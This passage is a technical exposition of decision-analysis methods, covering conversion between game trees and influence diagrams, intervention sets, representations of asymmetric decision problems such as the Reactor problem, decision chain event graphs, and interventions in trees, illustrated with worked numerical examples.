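Duarte and Solus's equivalence test for CStrees fails on the same pair. Both trees are CStrees, and their graphs match in each switch position. But the test also compares the graphs that represent the independences holding in every context. Those graphs have different colliders, so the test wrongly classifies the trees as not equivalent.

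## Converting between game trees and influence diagrams

The test in the previous section covers only trees of chance events. A tree with decisions also specifies what each agent knows when it chooses, which an influence diagram has to represent with arrows. Game theorists call such a tree a game tree if it has information sets and a payoff for each player at every leaf. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues published a procedure for converting an influence diagram into a game tree and another for the reverse. They use Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player. The machine diagram is a special case with only one player.

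### Howard and Matheson's conditions

The earliest method for solving an influence diagram was to turn it into a decision tree and fold the tree back. It comes from Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, and Qi and Poole (1993), in *A New Method for Influence Diagram Evaluation*, describe it in detail. The decision tree has no information sets, so the agent knows everything that comes before a decision on its path. A diagram therefore converts directly into such a tree only if

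- a directed path runs through all the decision nodes, which puts them in order,
- each decision node and its parents are also parents of every later decision, so the agent forgets nothing, and
- every variable with a directed path into a decision is also a parent of that decision, so the agent has observed it.

The machine diagram meets the first two conditions but not the last. Machine affects Result, which the agent observes before choosing Act, but the agent doesn't observe Machine itself. Reversing the arrow from Machine to Result fixes this.

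One can reverse an arrow $A \to B$ between two chance nodes if no other directed path leads from $A$ to $B$. Each node inherits the other's parents. Let $y$ stand for the values of the parents that $A$ and $B$ share, $x$ for those of $A$'s other parents, and $z$ for those of $B$'s other parents apart from $A$. Bayes' theorem then gives the new tables:

$$\Pr(b \mid x, y, z) = \sum_a \Pr(b \mid a, y, z)\Pr(a \mid x, y), \qquad \Pr(a \mid b, x, y, z) = \frac{\Pr(b \mid a, y, z)\Pr(a \mid x, y)}{\Pr(b \mid x, y, z)}.$$

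After the reversal, Result depends only on Test, and Machine depends on Test and Result. Their new tables contain exactly the probabilities needed for the tree in the agent's order. Every ancestor of Act is now also its parent, so one can expand the diagram into that tree by splitting on Test, Result, Act and Machine in turn.

Qi and Poole apply the method to a classic problem in which an oil prospector decides whether to order a seismic test and then whether to drill. The amount of oil affects the seismic structure of the site, which determines the test result, so two arrows need reversing. The tree then splits on six variables and has 432 paths when fully expanded. Only 108 of them can occur, because the test reveals the structure exactly and the result is "no observation" whenever the prospector skips the test. Most later algorithms avoid the tree and solve the diagram directly, following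 a method that Shachter published in 1986.

Zhang, Qi and Poole (1993) explain in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* that Howard and Matheson needed their conditions, and a limit of one utility node per diagram, to guarantee that a diagram could be converted to a tree. The conditions exclude some sensible models. In a longer version of the drilling problem, a prospector who strikes oil and gas must choose a sales policy for each, and neither choice has to come first. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the arrow from the seismic test to the oil sales policy. The prospector still remembers the test result, but it doesn't help once they have seen the oil. In such diagrams, a missing arrow can mean either that the agent doesn't know something or that the agent knows it but doesn't need it.

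### From a diagram to a game tree

A game tree can place a variable above a decision without letting the agent see it, because information sets record what the agent doesn't know. This makes Howard and Matheson's conditions unnecessary. The procedure that Hammond and colleagues give, based on one by Koller and Milch, works for any multi-agent influence diagram:

1. List the chance and decision variables in an order that puts each variable after its parents.
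2. Build a tree that splits on the variables in this order, with one branch for each value.
3. At each chance node, find the row of the variable's table that matches its parents' values on the path, and copy the probabilities onto the branches. Delete any branch with probability zero, along with everything below it.
4. Give each decision node to the player who owns the variable. Put two nodes for the same decision variable in one information set if and only if the paths to them agree on the values of that variable's parents.
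5. At each leaf, add up each player's utilities.

With the order Machine, Test, Result, Act, the machine diagram gives a tree with 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 leaves. Deleting the impossible branches, such as an alarm without a test, leaves 12. Each untested path still has a Result node whose only branch is "no result". Removing these two nodes gives the original state-first tree. Step 4 gives the same four information sets as before: one for Test, which has no parents, and three for Act, whose parents are Test and Result.

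The order is not always unique. Test could come before Machine, which gives a second tree with only one test node. But Machine has to come before Result, so this procedure can't produce the tree in the agent's order unless one first reverses the arrow between them.

The procedure also handles forgetting. In the shipping problem, where the agent forgets which road it used on Monday, the diagram has no arrow from Monday's choice to Tuesday's. The tree's two Tuesday nodes therefore have the same (empty) list of parent values and are in one information set. Howard and Matheson's method doesn't accept this diagram.

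A smaller tree is enough for finding the best policy or the equilibria of a game. It splits only on the decisions and their parents, so for the machine problem it leaves out Machine and has six leaves:

| Test | Result | Probability of the result | Average payoff if run | Payoff if repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No result | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Yes | Alarm | 0.26 | −11.8 | 2 |
| Yes | Silent | 0.74 | 8.19 | 2 |

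One has to calculate the 0.26 and the −11.8 from several of the diagram's tables. The 2021 procedure only adds up the utilities recorded at each leaf, which isn't enough here because the payoff from running the machine depends on a variable that is no longer in the tree. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues corrected this by using each player's expected utility given the values on the path. Their Python library produces these smaller trees and passes them to Gambit, a program for solving games. However, one can't recover the original diagram from the smaller tree, which no longer shows whether the machine was faulty.

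### Intervention sets

Converting a tree into a diagram requires information that the tree doesn't contain. The earlier tree for two coin flips, with its three chance nodes and four equally likely leaves, fits a story in which somebody flips a coin twice. It also fits a story in which somebody flips a coin and then either flips a second coin (after heads) or draws a ball from an urn whose balls are half red and half blue (after tails). The two trees are identical except for the names on the branches, but the first story has two variables and the second has three. No algorithm could distinguish the stories using only the tree's shape and probabilities, so the modeller has to supply the equivalence relation that the programmer on LessWrong asked about.

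Hammond and colleagues call each class in this relation an intervention set, since intervening on a variable affects all the nodes that stand for it. An intervention set contains either chance nodes or information sets that belong to one player. In their 2021 paper, it has to meet three conditions:

- **Equal options:** every node in the set has the same number of branches.
- **No repeats:** no path from the root to a leaf passes through the set more than once.
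- **Same knowledge:** at every information set in it, the player knows the values of the same earlier variables, though the values themselves may differ.

None of these conditions depends on probabilities or futures, so nodes in different stages and positions can form one intervention set, as the firm's four alarm nodes do. For decisions, an intervention set joins whole information sets. In the machine problem, for example, the information sets for an alarm and for silence are joined and become two contexts of one decision node.

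If the modeller doesn't group anything, every chance node and every information set becomes its own variable. The diagram is still valid but may be larger than necessary. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, two self-driving taxis choose in turn between waiting at a cheap hotel or an expensive one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. The ungrouped tree gives three decision nodes, but the modeller can reduce these to two by treating the second taxi's choice as a single decision, whichever hotel the first taxi picked.

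### Why each condition matters

Suppose that after silence the agent can run, repair or scrap the machine. After an alarm, it can only run the machine, which has an average payoff of −11.8, or repair it, which now has a payoff of −4. Merging the two information sets would violate the equal-options condition and let the agent scrap the machine after an alarm. The tree has no payoff for this, so the conversion procedure would enter 0. The best policy in the diagram would then be to scrap the machine after an alarm, which the tree doesn't allow.

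Counting the options isn't quite enough to prevent this. If one node has the options "run" and "repair" and another has "keep" and "sell", each has two options, but the merged node would have four, two of which are unavailable in each context. The modeller should also check that the labels match, and pair them up if they don't.

The ban on repeats stops someone from merging all three coin nodes into a single variable called "coin flip". On the path where the coin lands heads and then tails, this variable would need two values at once, and the graph would contain an arrow from the variable to itself. (For the same reason, the procedure needs a special adjustment if a path crosses one information set twice.)

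To see why the player must know the same variables, replace the alarm test with a hatch. Opening it costs 1 and shows the agent whether the machine is faulty. The best policy is to open the hatch, run a sound machine and repair a faulty one, which is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Leaving the hatch closed is worth at most 4. Now suppose that a modeller merges all the run-or-repair nodes into one decision, although the agent knows the machine's state in some of them but not in others. The diagram will be wrong whether or not it includes an arrow from Machine to this decision:

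- With the arrow, the agent can see the fault through a closed hatch, and the best policy appears to be worth 8.6.
- Without the arrow, the agent can't use what it sees through an open hatch, and the best policy appears to be worth 4.

Adding a variable, View, solves the problem. View is "faulty" or "sound" if the hatch is open and "nothing" if it is closed. The agent then always knows the value of View, and an arrow from View to the decision gives the correct 7.6.

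In 2023, Hammond and colleagues replaced the same-knowledge condition with a requirement that every path to a node in an intervention set pass through the same intervention sets beforehand. This applies to chance nodes as well as decisions, so it rules out cycles that the earlier conditions missed. Merging the nodes for each variable would create a cycle if $X$ comes before $Y$ on one branch and after it on another. The new condition is also stricter about chance events that come after an optional test. For example, if only some paths include a test result, the nodes for tomorrow's weather can't form one variable until the modeller adds a placeholder result to the other paths.

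But the new condition doesn't guarantee that the player knows the same variables throughout an intervention set. In the hatch example, every path to a run-or-repair node passes through the machine's state and the choice about the hatch, so the 2023 definition allows the merge that produced the false 8.6. The rest of the 2023 procedure still relies on the player's knowledge being the same throughout the set, and treats this as a consequence of the new definition. A modeller should therefore check both conditions.

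### From a game tree to a diagram

Once the modeller has chosen the intervention sets, the procedure is mechanical and always gives the same diagram:

1. Treat the tree as a graph whose arrows run from each node to the nodes directly below it. Replace each leaf with one utility node per player.
2. For each information set, list what the player knows, meaning the earlier variables that have the same value on every path into the set.
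3. Merge the nodes in each information set into one decision node.
4. Add an arrow to every node from each of its ancestors. Then delete the arrows into each decision node from variables that the player doesn't know.
5. Merge the nodes in each intervention set, and merge any utility nodes that have the same owner and the same parents.
6. Fill in the tables for the chance and utility nodes by copying probabilities and payoffs from the matching paths. If a row matches no path, give a chance variable a special null value and a utility node the value 0.

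The decision nodes have no tables until the players choose their policies. The 2023 version also lets the modeller decide which payoffs belong to the same utility node by grouping leaves into intervention sets.

Step 4 removes unnecessary arrows only if they point into decision nodes. Chance and utility nodes keep an arrow from every earlier variable, even if that variable makes no difference. Suppose the modeller groups the 1,023 coin nodes for ten independent flips into ten intervention sets. The procedure returns a network with ten nodes, as the programmer wanted, but it also has 45 arrows, all of them unnecessary.

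The rule from the previous section can remove these arrows, because it keeps an arrow only if changing the first variable alone can change the second variable's probabilities. This comparison should skip rows that match no path, because their nulls and zeros only fill the table. Otherwise, a payoff of 0 for an impossible combination could make an irrelevant variable seem to affect the payoff.

The modeller therefore answers the two-coin question by first specifying which nodes represent the same flip, then comparing probabilities to find which flips depend on one another.

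Filling tables in this way can also waste space. Hammond and colleagues state that a diagram never needs more space than the game tree and often needs exponentially less. But this assumes that each variable's table is written as a small tree, like the payoff tree in the section on context-specific independence. A payoff table for the machine problem with Machine, Test, Result and Act as parents would have 24 rows, while the game tree has only 12 leaves.

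### Adding a placeholder to the machine problem

In the machine problem's original tree, an agent that skips the test never reaches a Result node, so it knows only the value of Test when it chooses between run and repair. After an alarm or silence, it knows the values of both Test and Result. Under the same-knowledge condition, the modeller can therefore merge the run-or-repair information sets for alarm and silence into one decision, but must keep the set for the skipped test separate.

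The diagram then has two run-or-repair decisions, one that matters only if the agent skips the test and one that matters only if the agent performs it. It also has two payoff nodes, and the one that doesn't apply has value 0.

To get a single decision, the modeller adds a Result node to each untested path, with "no result" as a placeholder value. The equal-options condition requires all four Result nodes to have the same number of branches, so each one needs "alarm", "silent" and "no result", with probability zero for the impossible ones. The procedure for turning a diagram into a tree deletes these zero-probability branches, so the modeller has to restore them before converting its output back. The conversion then returns the original five-node diagram plus an unnecessary arrow from Result to Payoff, which the modeller removes by comparing the possible rows.

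| | Without placeholder | With placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Run-or-repair decision nodes | 2 | 1 |
| Contexts for those nodes | 8 | 6 |
| Contexts that can't occur | 5 | 3 |
| Deterministic policies, including the choice to test | 512 | 128 |
| Classes of policies that differ only in impossible contexts | 16 | 16 |

Without the placeholder, the decision for untested machines has two contexts, one for each value of Test. The decision for tested machines has six, because Result can be "alarm", "silent" or null. Both diagrams have the same number of classes, so the placeholder changes the diagram's size but not the agent's actual choices.

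### Null contexts

Hammond and colleagues call a decision context null if no policy can reach it, like the three impossible contexts in the machine diagram, or if every player gets a utility of 0 from there whatever anyone does. Their 2021 definition of equivalence between a tree and a diagram allows policies that differ only in null contexts to count as the same.

The second case is awkward because it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose an agent can turn down a deal, which gives a payoff of 0, and then leave by the front or the back door. The choice of door is a null context, so two policies that differ only in that choice can count as one. Adding 5 to every payoff would leave the decision problem unchanged, but the context would no longer be null. Hammond and colleagues dropped this case in 2023, so their revised definition ignores only contexts that no policy can reach.

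### What the conversions preserve

In both procedures, the tree and the diagram are equivalent in that a player can copy its rule for each information set to the matching decision context, or the reverse, and get the same expected utility. The full conversions also preserve the probability of every outcome, because each path through the tree matches one assignment of values in the diagram. The smaller tree, which leaves out variables that no agent observes, preserves only the expected utilities.

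Nash equilibria therefore carry over in both directions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. If a player could gain by deviating in the diagram, it would gain the same amount from the matching deviation in the tree. An equilibrium may not exist. For example, the shipping game has none in behavioural strategies, so its diagram has none either.

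Trembling-hand perfect equilibria also carry over in both directions. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of modified games in which every player must choose each available option with at least some small probability, as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Imposing the same minimum probabilities on the tree and the diagram keeps them equivalent. Any extra minimums in the diagram's null contexts do not affect the payoffs.

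A subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, but the reverse is not always true. A subgame is a part of the game that players can solve separately from the rest, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, but the diagram may have additional subgames, so subgame perfection can be a stricter requirement in the diagram.

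Hammond and colleagues use a variation on their hiring example to show how extra subgames arise. In this version, the firm cares only about whether an applicant went to university. It gets 1 for hiring a graduate, −1 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone. A job is worth 3 to the applicant, and going to university costs 1 for a hard-working applicant and 2 for a lazy one. The policies "never go to university" and "reject everyone" form a Nash equilibrium, because an applicant who got a degree would bear its cost and still be rejected, and the firm meets only non-graduates, whom it does better to reject.

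In the tree, a subgame has to be a complete subtree that doesn't split any information set. Each of the hiring algorithm's information sets has one node in the hard-working half of the tree and one in the lazy half. This makes the whole game the only subgame, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

In the diagram, the hiring decision for graduates is a subgame. The firm gets 1 from hiring a graduate and 0 from rejecting one, so rejecting everyone is not a best response there, and the equilibrium in which the firm does so is not subgame perfect. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every applicant goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Trembling-hand perfection rules out the equilibrium in which the firm rejects everyone in both forms, since some applicants would go to university by mistake and the firm would do better to hire them.

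D-separation shows why the diagram can isolate the hiring decision. To check whether a variable matters when choosing a rule for a decision, one gives the variable an imaginary extra parent. The variable doesn't matter if the decision and its parents d-separate the extra parent from the player's payoffs further down the graph. In the variation, the applicant's education blocks every path from the extra parent of either temperament or the education decision to the firm's payoff. The firm can therefore choose the best rule without knowing how applicants decide.

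In the original example, the firm's payoff depends on temperament instead. Education is then a collider between temperament and the extra parent of the education decision, so observing education opens a path from that parent to the firm's payoff. How much the firm can infer about temperament from a degree depends on which applicants choose to get one. The firm therefore has to know the applicants' policy, and the hiring decision is no longer a separate subgame.

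The 2021 paper also claims that matching subgames give exactly the same payoffs, but Hammond and colleagues corrected this claim in 2023. Suppose the machine diagram had a separate utility node for the cost of the test. A subgame that starts after the agent has chosen to test can leave this node out, so its payoffs are 1 higher than those in the matching part of the tree. The difference is the same for every policy within the subgame, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

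## Decision problems in which some variables do not always exist

In the machine problem, a test result exists only if the agent runs the test. *stCEG* distinguishes this structural asymmetry from context-specific independence, where every variable exists but some make no difference in certain contexts.

*A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems* (Bielza and Shenoy, 1999) calls a problem asymmetric if its decision tree has fewer root-to-leaf paths than its variables have combinations of values. The machine problem is asymmetric because its tree has 12 paths, while its variables have 24 combinations of values when "no result" is included as a value of Result.

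Counting paths can miss asymmetries in what the agent knows. Suppose a doctor gives every patient a blood test and a urine test, chooses which to do first, and has to decide on treatment after seeing only the first result. The tree has 16 paths, and the four two-valued variables (order, blood, urine and treatment) have 16 combinations. But the treatment decision follows the blood result on some paths and the urine result on others. In their 2011 review, Bielza and colleagues add a requirement that this problem fails: a symmetric problem must have a tree whose variables come in the same order on every path. They distinguish three kinds of asymmetry:

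- **Chance:** what happened earlier affects which values a chance variable can take, or whether it exists at all.
- **Decision:** what happened earlier affects which options the agent has, or whether it has a choice at all.
- **Information:** the order of the variables differs between paths.

### What placeholders cost

A placeholder such as "no result" adds few impossible combinations if only one variable needs it, but their number multiplies as more variables do. Suppose an agent can run up to ten tests before a final decision, and each test has two possible results. Each test then has three possible outcomes (skipped, or one of the two results), but combining a yes-or-no choice with a three-valued result (the two results and the placeholder) gives six. If the agent remembers everything, the final decision has 6¹⁰ contexts, or about 60 million. Only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them can occur, and the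 rest are null contexts.

Options that are only sometimes available need similar treatment. The modeler can give an unavailable option a huge negative payoff so that the best policy never includes it. This avoids the error in the earlier example, where a payoff of 0 made scrapping the machine look attractive. However, the payoff then depends on whatever makes the option unavailable, so the diagram may need another arrow.

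Placeholders are riskier for variables that affect other variables. Suppose a patient's blood sugar affects the sugar in their urine, and a modeller adds "not measured" as a possible value of blood sugar. The diagram now needs a probability of sugary urine given "not measured", although the patient has some level of blood sugar whether or not anyone measures it. Bielza and colleagues warn that such numbers are hard to make up without contradicting the original probabilities. It is safer to leave the blood sugar variable unchanged and add a separate variable for the test result, like View in the hatch example.

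This becomes unwieldy when the doctor can order tests in any sequence. In Bielza and colleagues' diabetes example, the doctor can order up to two tests, choosing from two kinds. The diagram has one variable for the first result and one for the second, each with five values (high or normal blood sugar, high or normal urine sugar, and no result). Bielza and colleagues consider this approach intractable for 20 tests. A later format, the unconstrained influence diagram, leaves the order of the tests open, and sequential influence diagrams also avoid the extra result variables. But finding the best order can still be intractable when there are many tests.

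### The Reactor problem

Bielza and Shenoy compare four ways of representing an asymmetric decision problem in which an electricity company can build a conventional reactor, an advanced reactor or neither. Building neither earns nothing.

| Reactor | Outcome | Probability | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | No failure | 0.98 | 8 |
| Conventional | Failure | 0.02 | −4 |
| Advanced | No failure | 0.66 | 12 |
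| Advanced | Limited accident | 0.244 | −6 |
| Advanced | Major accident | 0.096 | −10 |

Before choosing, the company can spend $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. The result is bad, good or excellent. If it is bad, the regulator forbids the advanced reactor.

Without the test, a conventional reactor is worth $7.76 billion on average and an advanced one $5.50 billion. With the test, the three results have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Before the cost of the test, an advanced reactor is worth −7.2 after a bad result, 0.65 after a good one and 10.04 after an excellent one. The company should therefore run the test and build the advanced reactor only if the result is excellent, which is worth 0.4 × 7.76 + 0.6 × 10.04 − 1 = $8.13 billion. (The regulator's ban doesn't affect the best policy, because an advanced reactor would lose money on average after a bad result anyway.)

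The tree has 21 paths. The five variables have 108 combinations of values, or 144 if the test result can also be "no result".

### Four representations

A decision tree leaves out any variable that doesn't exist on a path, so it needs no placeholders. But the tree still grows exponentially, and the company has to apply Bayes' theorem before drawing it.

In *Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams*, Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993) keep the influence diagram but replace its tables with small trees called distribution trees. These resemble the payoff tree in the section on context-specific independence. In the machine problem, the distribution tree for Result would split on Test first, and on Machine only if the agent runs the test. The distribution tree for Act would list the agent's options in the three contexts that can occur and omit the other three.

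Bielza and Shenoy's main concern about distribution trees is that they repeat information. In the Reactor problem, the distribution trees for the test result and the reactor decision both show that skipping the test gives no result. If the modeller forgets to remove an impossible branch from one of these trees, the software does unnecessary work, while removing a possible branch makes the model wrong. Software could prevent some of these errors by automatically removing from later trees any branch the modeller removed from an earlier one.

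Even with correct trees, the standard solution method does some unnecessary calculations. For example, it calculates the −7.2 for an advanced reactor after a bad result because it doesn't use the regulator's ban until a later step. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 1994) avoids such calculations by extending the diagram slightly and evaluating it from the top down.

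Shenoy's valuation networks have separate nodes for probabilities, payoffs and constraints, each linked to the variables it involves. In the Reactor problem, one constraint node lists the 11 permitted combinations of test choice, result and reactor, and another rules out a bad result for an advanced reactor that would work. Each constraint appears only once, and the software uses the constraints to determine which combinations it can ignore. Valuation networks also accept probability models that don't come from a Bayesian network. But they are harder to interpret, still need the "no result" placeholder, and can't show that the conventional reactor's safety is irrelevant if the company doesn't build one.

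Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagrams have one node per variable, like influence diagrams, but their arrows show what comes next. An arrow labelled "test" leads from the test decision to the result, and an arrow labelled "no test" goes straight to the reactor decision. The diagram's six paths summarise the 21 paths in the tree, without placeholders. However, the diagram doesn't contain the probabilities, so the modeller also needs an influence diagram and a large table that repeats information from both. The influence diagram and the table are inconsistent because only the influence diagram includes "no result" as a possible test result.

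Bielza and Shenoy's 1998 supplement to the comparison counts the arithmetic operations that each method takes:

| Method | Size for the Reactor problem | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 21 paths | 63 |
| Influence diagram with distribution trees | 9 nodes and 8 distribution trees | 69 |
| Valuation network | 13 nodes | 116 |
| Sequential decision diagram | 6 nodes, plus an influence diagram and a table | 79 |

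They warn against ranking the methods by their results on one problem, and they suspect that one could construct a problem to favour any given method. They also note that encoding asymmetries can add more work than it saves if few combinations are impossible.

The valuation network takes 47 more operations than the influence diagram, all from averaging over the two reactors' outcomes, including cases where the company doesn't build the reactor in question. The decision tree does the same calculation for the conventional reactor four times, and doing it once would reduce the tree's total from 63 operations to 54. But Bielza and Shenoy consider this hard to automate, because the software has to build the full tree before it can find the repeated parts.

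### Decision chain event graphs

*Decision making with decision event graphs* (Cowell, Thwaites and Smith, 2010) and *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (Thwaites and Smith, 2017) extend chain event graphs to decisions, using a method based on merging. They start from a tree in observation order, where variables appear in the order the agent learns or chooses them, and merge all nodes that share a position, including decision nodes.

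In one of Thwaites and Smith's examples, a prospector can test a site for oil at a cost of 10 or let a rival test it for a fee of 20. The result is good with probability 0.66, whoever tests the site. If the rival gets a good result, the prospector loses the site. If the prospector gets a good result, they can drill at a cost of 30 or sell the drilling rights for 40. After a bad result from either test, the prospector can drill at the same cost or sell the rights for 10. Finding oil is worth 100 and has probability 0.818 after a good result and 0.176 after a bad one.

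The prospector's two drilling decisions after a bad result have the same future, so they merge, and so do the two chance nodes for oil below them. The tree has 19 nodes and the graph has eight, including a single sink that replaces the leaves.

This merge is possible only because the graph puts each cost and fee on the branch where it arises. If all the payoffs were at the leaves, selling the rights after a bad result would pay 30 if the rival did the test (20 + 10) and 0 if the prospector did (10 − 10). The two decision nodes would then not match, even though the earlier fee or cost does not affect whether to drill.

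To find the best policy, one gives the sink a value of 0 and works backwards. For each node $w$, let $e$ range over its branches, and let $u(e)$ be the payoff on a branch, $p(e)$ its probability if $w$ is a chance node, and $w_e$ the node it leads to. Then

$$V(w) = \begin{cases} \sum_e p(e)\,[u(e) + V(w_e)] & \text{if } w \text{ is a chance node} \\ \max_e\,[u(e) + V(w_e)] & \text{if } w \text{ is a decision node.} \end{cases}$$

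After a bad result, drilling is worth 17.6 − 30 = −12.4, so the prospector should sell the rights for 10. After a good result, drilling is worth 81.8 − 30 = 51.8, which is more than the 40 from selling. Doing the test is therefore worth 0.66 × 51.8 + 0.34 × 10 − 10 = 27.6, while letting the rival do it is worth 20 + 0.34 × 10 = 23.4, so the prospector should do the test.

Cowell and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same answer on the merged graph as on the tree. The proof works back from the sink. Suppose the tree nodes merged into any one later position all have the same value. The procedure then averages or maximises over the same numbers at each tree node merged into the current position, so these nodes have equal values too.

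### A decision that stops mattering

Thwaites and Smith's main example involves a doctor who chooses between two treatments. Some patients react badly to treatment 1 at first, but nobody reacts badly to treatment 2. The doctor sees any bad reaction and whether the patient responds to the treatment, then chooses between two ways to continue. Given the treatment, the response is independent of the initial reaction. A hidden condition affects both the response and the patient's later health, but the doctor never learns who has it. Patients who don't respond end up with the lowest of five health ratings, whatever the doctor does next.

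The tree splits on treatment, response, reaction, continuation and hidden condition, in that order, and has 24 paths. Merging matching chance nodes and combining leaves with the same rating gives a graph with 19 nodes and five ratings. It then simplifies in three steps:

1. **Merge the decision nodes.** For patients on treatment 1, the continuation decision has the same future whether or not they reacted badly. This reduces the six continuation nodes to four.
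2. **Delete the reaction nodes.** All the branches of each of the four reaction nodes now lead to the same place. Thwaites and Smith call such idle nodes "barren" and delete them.
3. **Delete the idle nodes for patients who didn't respond.** These patients get the lowest rating with or without the hidden condition, and whichever way the doctor continues. This removes two continuation nodes and two hidden-condition nodes.

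The final graph has nine nodes and five ratings. The doctor has a continuation decision to make only if the patient responds. Writing $t$ for the treatment, $c$ for the way of continuing, $h$ for the hidden condition and $U_0$ for the utility of the lowest rating, the best expected utility is

$$\max_t \Big[\Pr(\text{no response} \mid t)\,U_0 + \Pr(\text{response} \mid t)\max_c \sum_h \Pr(h \mid t, \text{response})\,U(h, c)\Big].$$

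The simplification also means the doctor has to estimate only four probabilities instead of seven. For example, the doctor no longer needs to know how common the hidden condition is among patients who don't respond.

Thwaites and Smith's deletion algorithm goes through the nodes once, starting from the root. In other problems, this could miss a node that becomes idle only after the algorithm deletes the nodes below it. Working back from the leaves avoids this.

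The usual simplifications of an influence diagram also show that the initial reaction is irrelevant. The arrows can't show that the second decision matters only for patients who respond, but the distribution tree for the payoff can, as Thwaites and Smith acknowledge. Their graph therefore makes this fact easier to see than a diagram with distribution trees does, but it doesn't add information.

### Weighing the advantages

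Thwaites and Smith claim that decision chain event graphs can represent every kind of asymmetry without placeholders or extra tables. They also prove that any discrete influence diagram with one utility node can be converted into such a graph, and state that the result holds for several utility nodes. Converting a decision chain event graph into an influence diagram often requires placeholders.

Their size comparisons are less convincing. For the two-treatment problem, they compare their final graph, which has 14 nodes including the ratings, with an 11-node valuation network. But the valuation network still includes the initial reaction, which they deleted from their graph. Before the three simplifying steps, their graph had 24 nodes. The influence diagram has six, though it needs distribution trees to show the asymmetries.

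Cowell and colleagues give an example that favours their graph more clearly. The police suspect a man of breaking a window during a burglary. They can test his coat and trousers for glass, separately or together, before releasing him or taking him to court. Merging reduces the decision nodes from 11 to 5, because every positive test leads to the same decision. An influence diagram would need 74 table entries, while the graph needs at most 24. These counts are for ordinary tables, and Cowell and colleagues accept that both forms could be stored more compactly.

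They drew this graph from the description of the problem, without drawing the tree first. This works when the modeller can see which histories have the same future. The general procedure starts from the full tree, which has more than a million paths for 20 two-valued variables, even if the merged graph is small. Thwaites and Smith say that an efficient way to convert influence diagrams into their graphs would be useful, but they don't provide one.

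*A comparison of graphical methods* (2024), which applies several methods to the Meredith Kercher murder case, finds chain event graphs less compact than Bayesian networks, especially for symmetric problems. It also describes the software for chain event graphs as about 30 years behind. Thwaites and Smith report that doctors, social scientists and military clients seemed to find independence easier to read from their graphs than from sequential influence diagrams, but accept that this may reflect the problems they worked on. Their method looks most useful for very asymmetric problems that either are small enough to draw as a tree or have repeated parts that are obvious in advance.

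### Why the tree's order matters

In a tree drawn in observation order, an agent with perfect recall can tell all its decision nodes apart. If two of them have the same future, an option that is best at one is also best at the other, so merging them, which forces the same choice at both, does not lower the best achievable payoff. The merged graph does allow fewer policies than the tree. For example, the prospector can no longer plan to drill after a bad result from the rival's test but sell after a bad result from their own.

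This argument fails if the tree puts hidden states first. In the state-first tree for the machine problem, nodes that share a position can belong to different information sets. Merging these nodes would make the agent ignore the alarm, so the best value would fall from 6.58 to 4. Merging them and also ignoring the information sets would again give the incorrect value of 8.6.

Cowell and colleagues' definition of a stage for decision nodes could encourage such merges. It puts two nodes in the same stage if the agent's rule would not depend on which node the agent had reached, either because the agent can't tell them apart or because the difference has no consequences. With perfect recall, only the second reason can apply in a tree drawn in observation order, but in a state-first tree the modeller has to check which reason applies.

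One can solve a state-first tree correctly by making one choice for each information set. Shenoy (1995), in *A New Pruning Method for Solving Decision Trees and Game Trees*, multiplies each leaf's payoff by the chance probabilities on its path, adds up these products for each option across the whole information set, and picks the option with the largest total. For a tested machine, this gives:

| Information set | Run | Repair |
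|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.18 × (−21) + 0.08 × 9 = −3.06 | 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 |
| Silence | 0.02 × (−21) + 0.72 × 9 = 6.06 | 0.74 × 2 = 1.48 |

The agent repairs the machine after an alarm and runs it after silence. The two best totals are 0.52 and 6.06, which add up to 6.58. This method doesn't require the modeller to calculate the probability of a fault given an alarm.

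## Interventions in trees and in graphs

A tree that starts with hidden states is harder to solve than one in the agent's order, but it can be better for predicting the effects of an intervention. An intervention changes how one part of a process works and leaves the rest alone. In a Bayesian network, it replaces the rule for a variable. For example, setting off the machine's alarm by hand means deleting the arrows into Result and fixing its value at "alarm". In a tree, an intervention gives new branch probabilities to chosen nodes and keeps the probabilities everywhere else. Forcing a branch means giving it probability one.

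Suppose an intervention fixes the variables in a set $I$ at the values $z_I$, written $\mathrm{do}(z_I)$. An outcome $x$ that disagrees with $z_I$ then has probability zero. If it agrees, its probability is

$$\prod_{i \notin I} \Pr(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \ \text{ in a network} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_{i \notin I} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \ \text{ in a tree.}$$

Both formulas drop the factors for the fixed variables. Leonelli and Varando use the second to define the causal model of a staged tree. The two formulas agree if the order of the variables in the tree is consistent with the network's arrows.

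### Forcing a branch and conditioning on it

Suppose the agent always tests the machine. Conditioning on hearing the alarm removes the silent paths and rescales the probabilities of the remaining paths to sum to 1. Forcing the alarm to sound changes the branch probabilities at the two Result nodes but not at the root.

| Path | Original | After hearing the alarm | After forcing the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
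| Faulty, alarm | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Faulty, silent | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Sound, silent | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm is evidence of a fault only if it goes off by itself. If the agent knows that somebody set off the alarm by hand, it should run the machine, which is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 21 = 3, compared with 2 for repairing it. After a genuine alarm, running the machine is worth −11.8.

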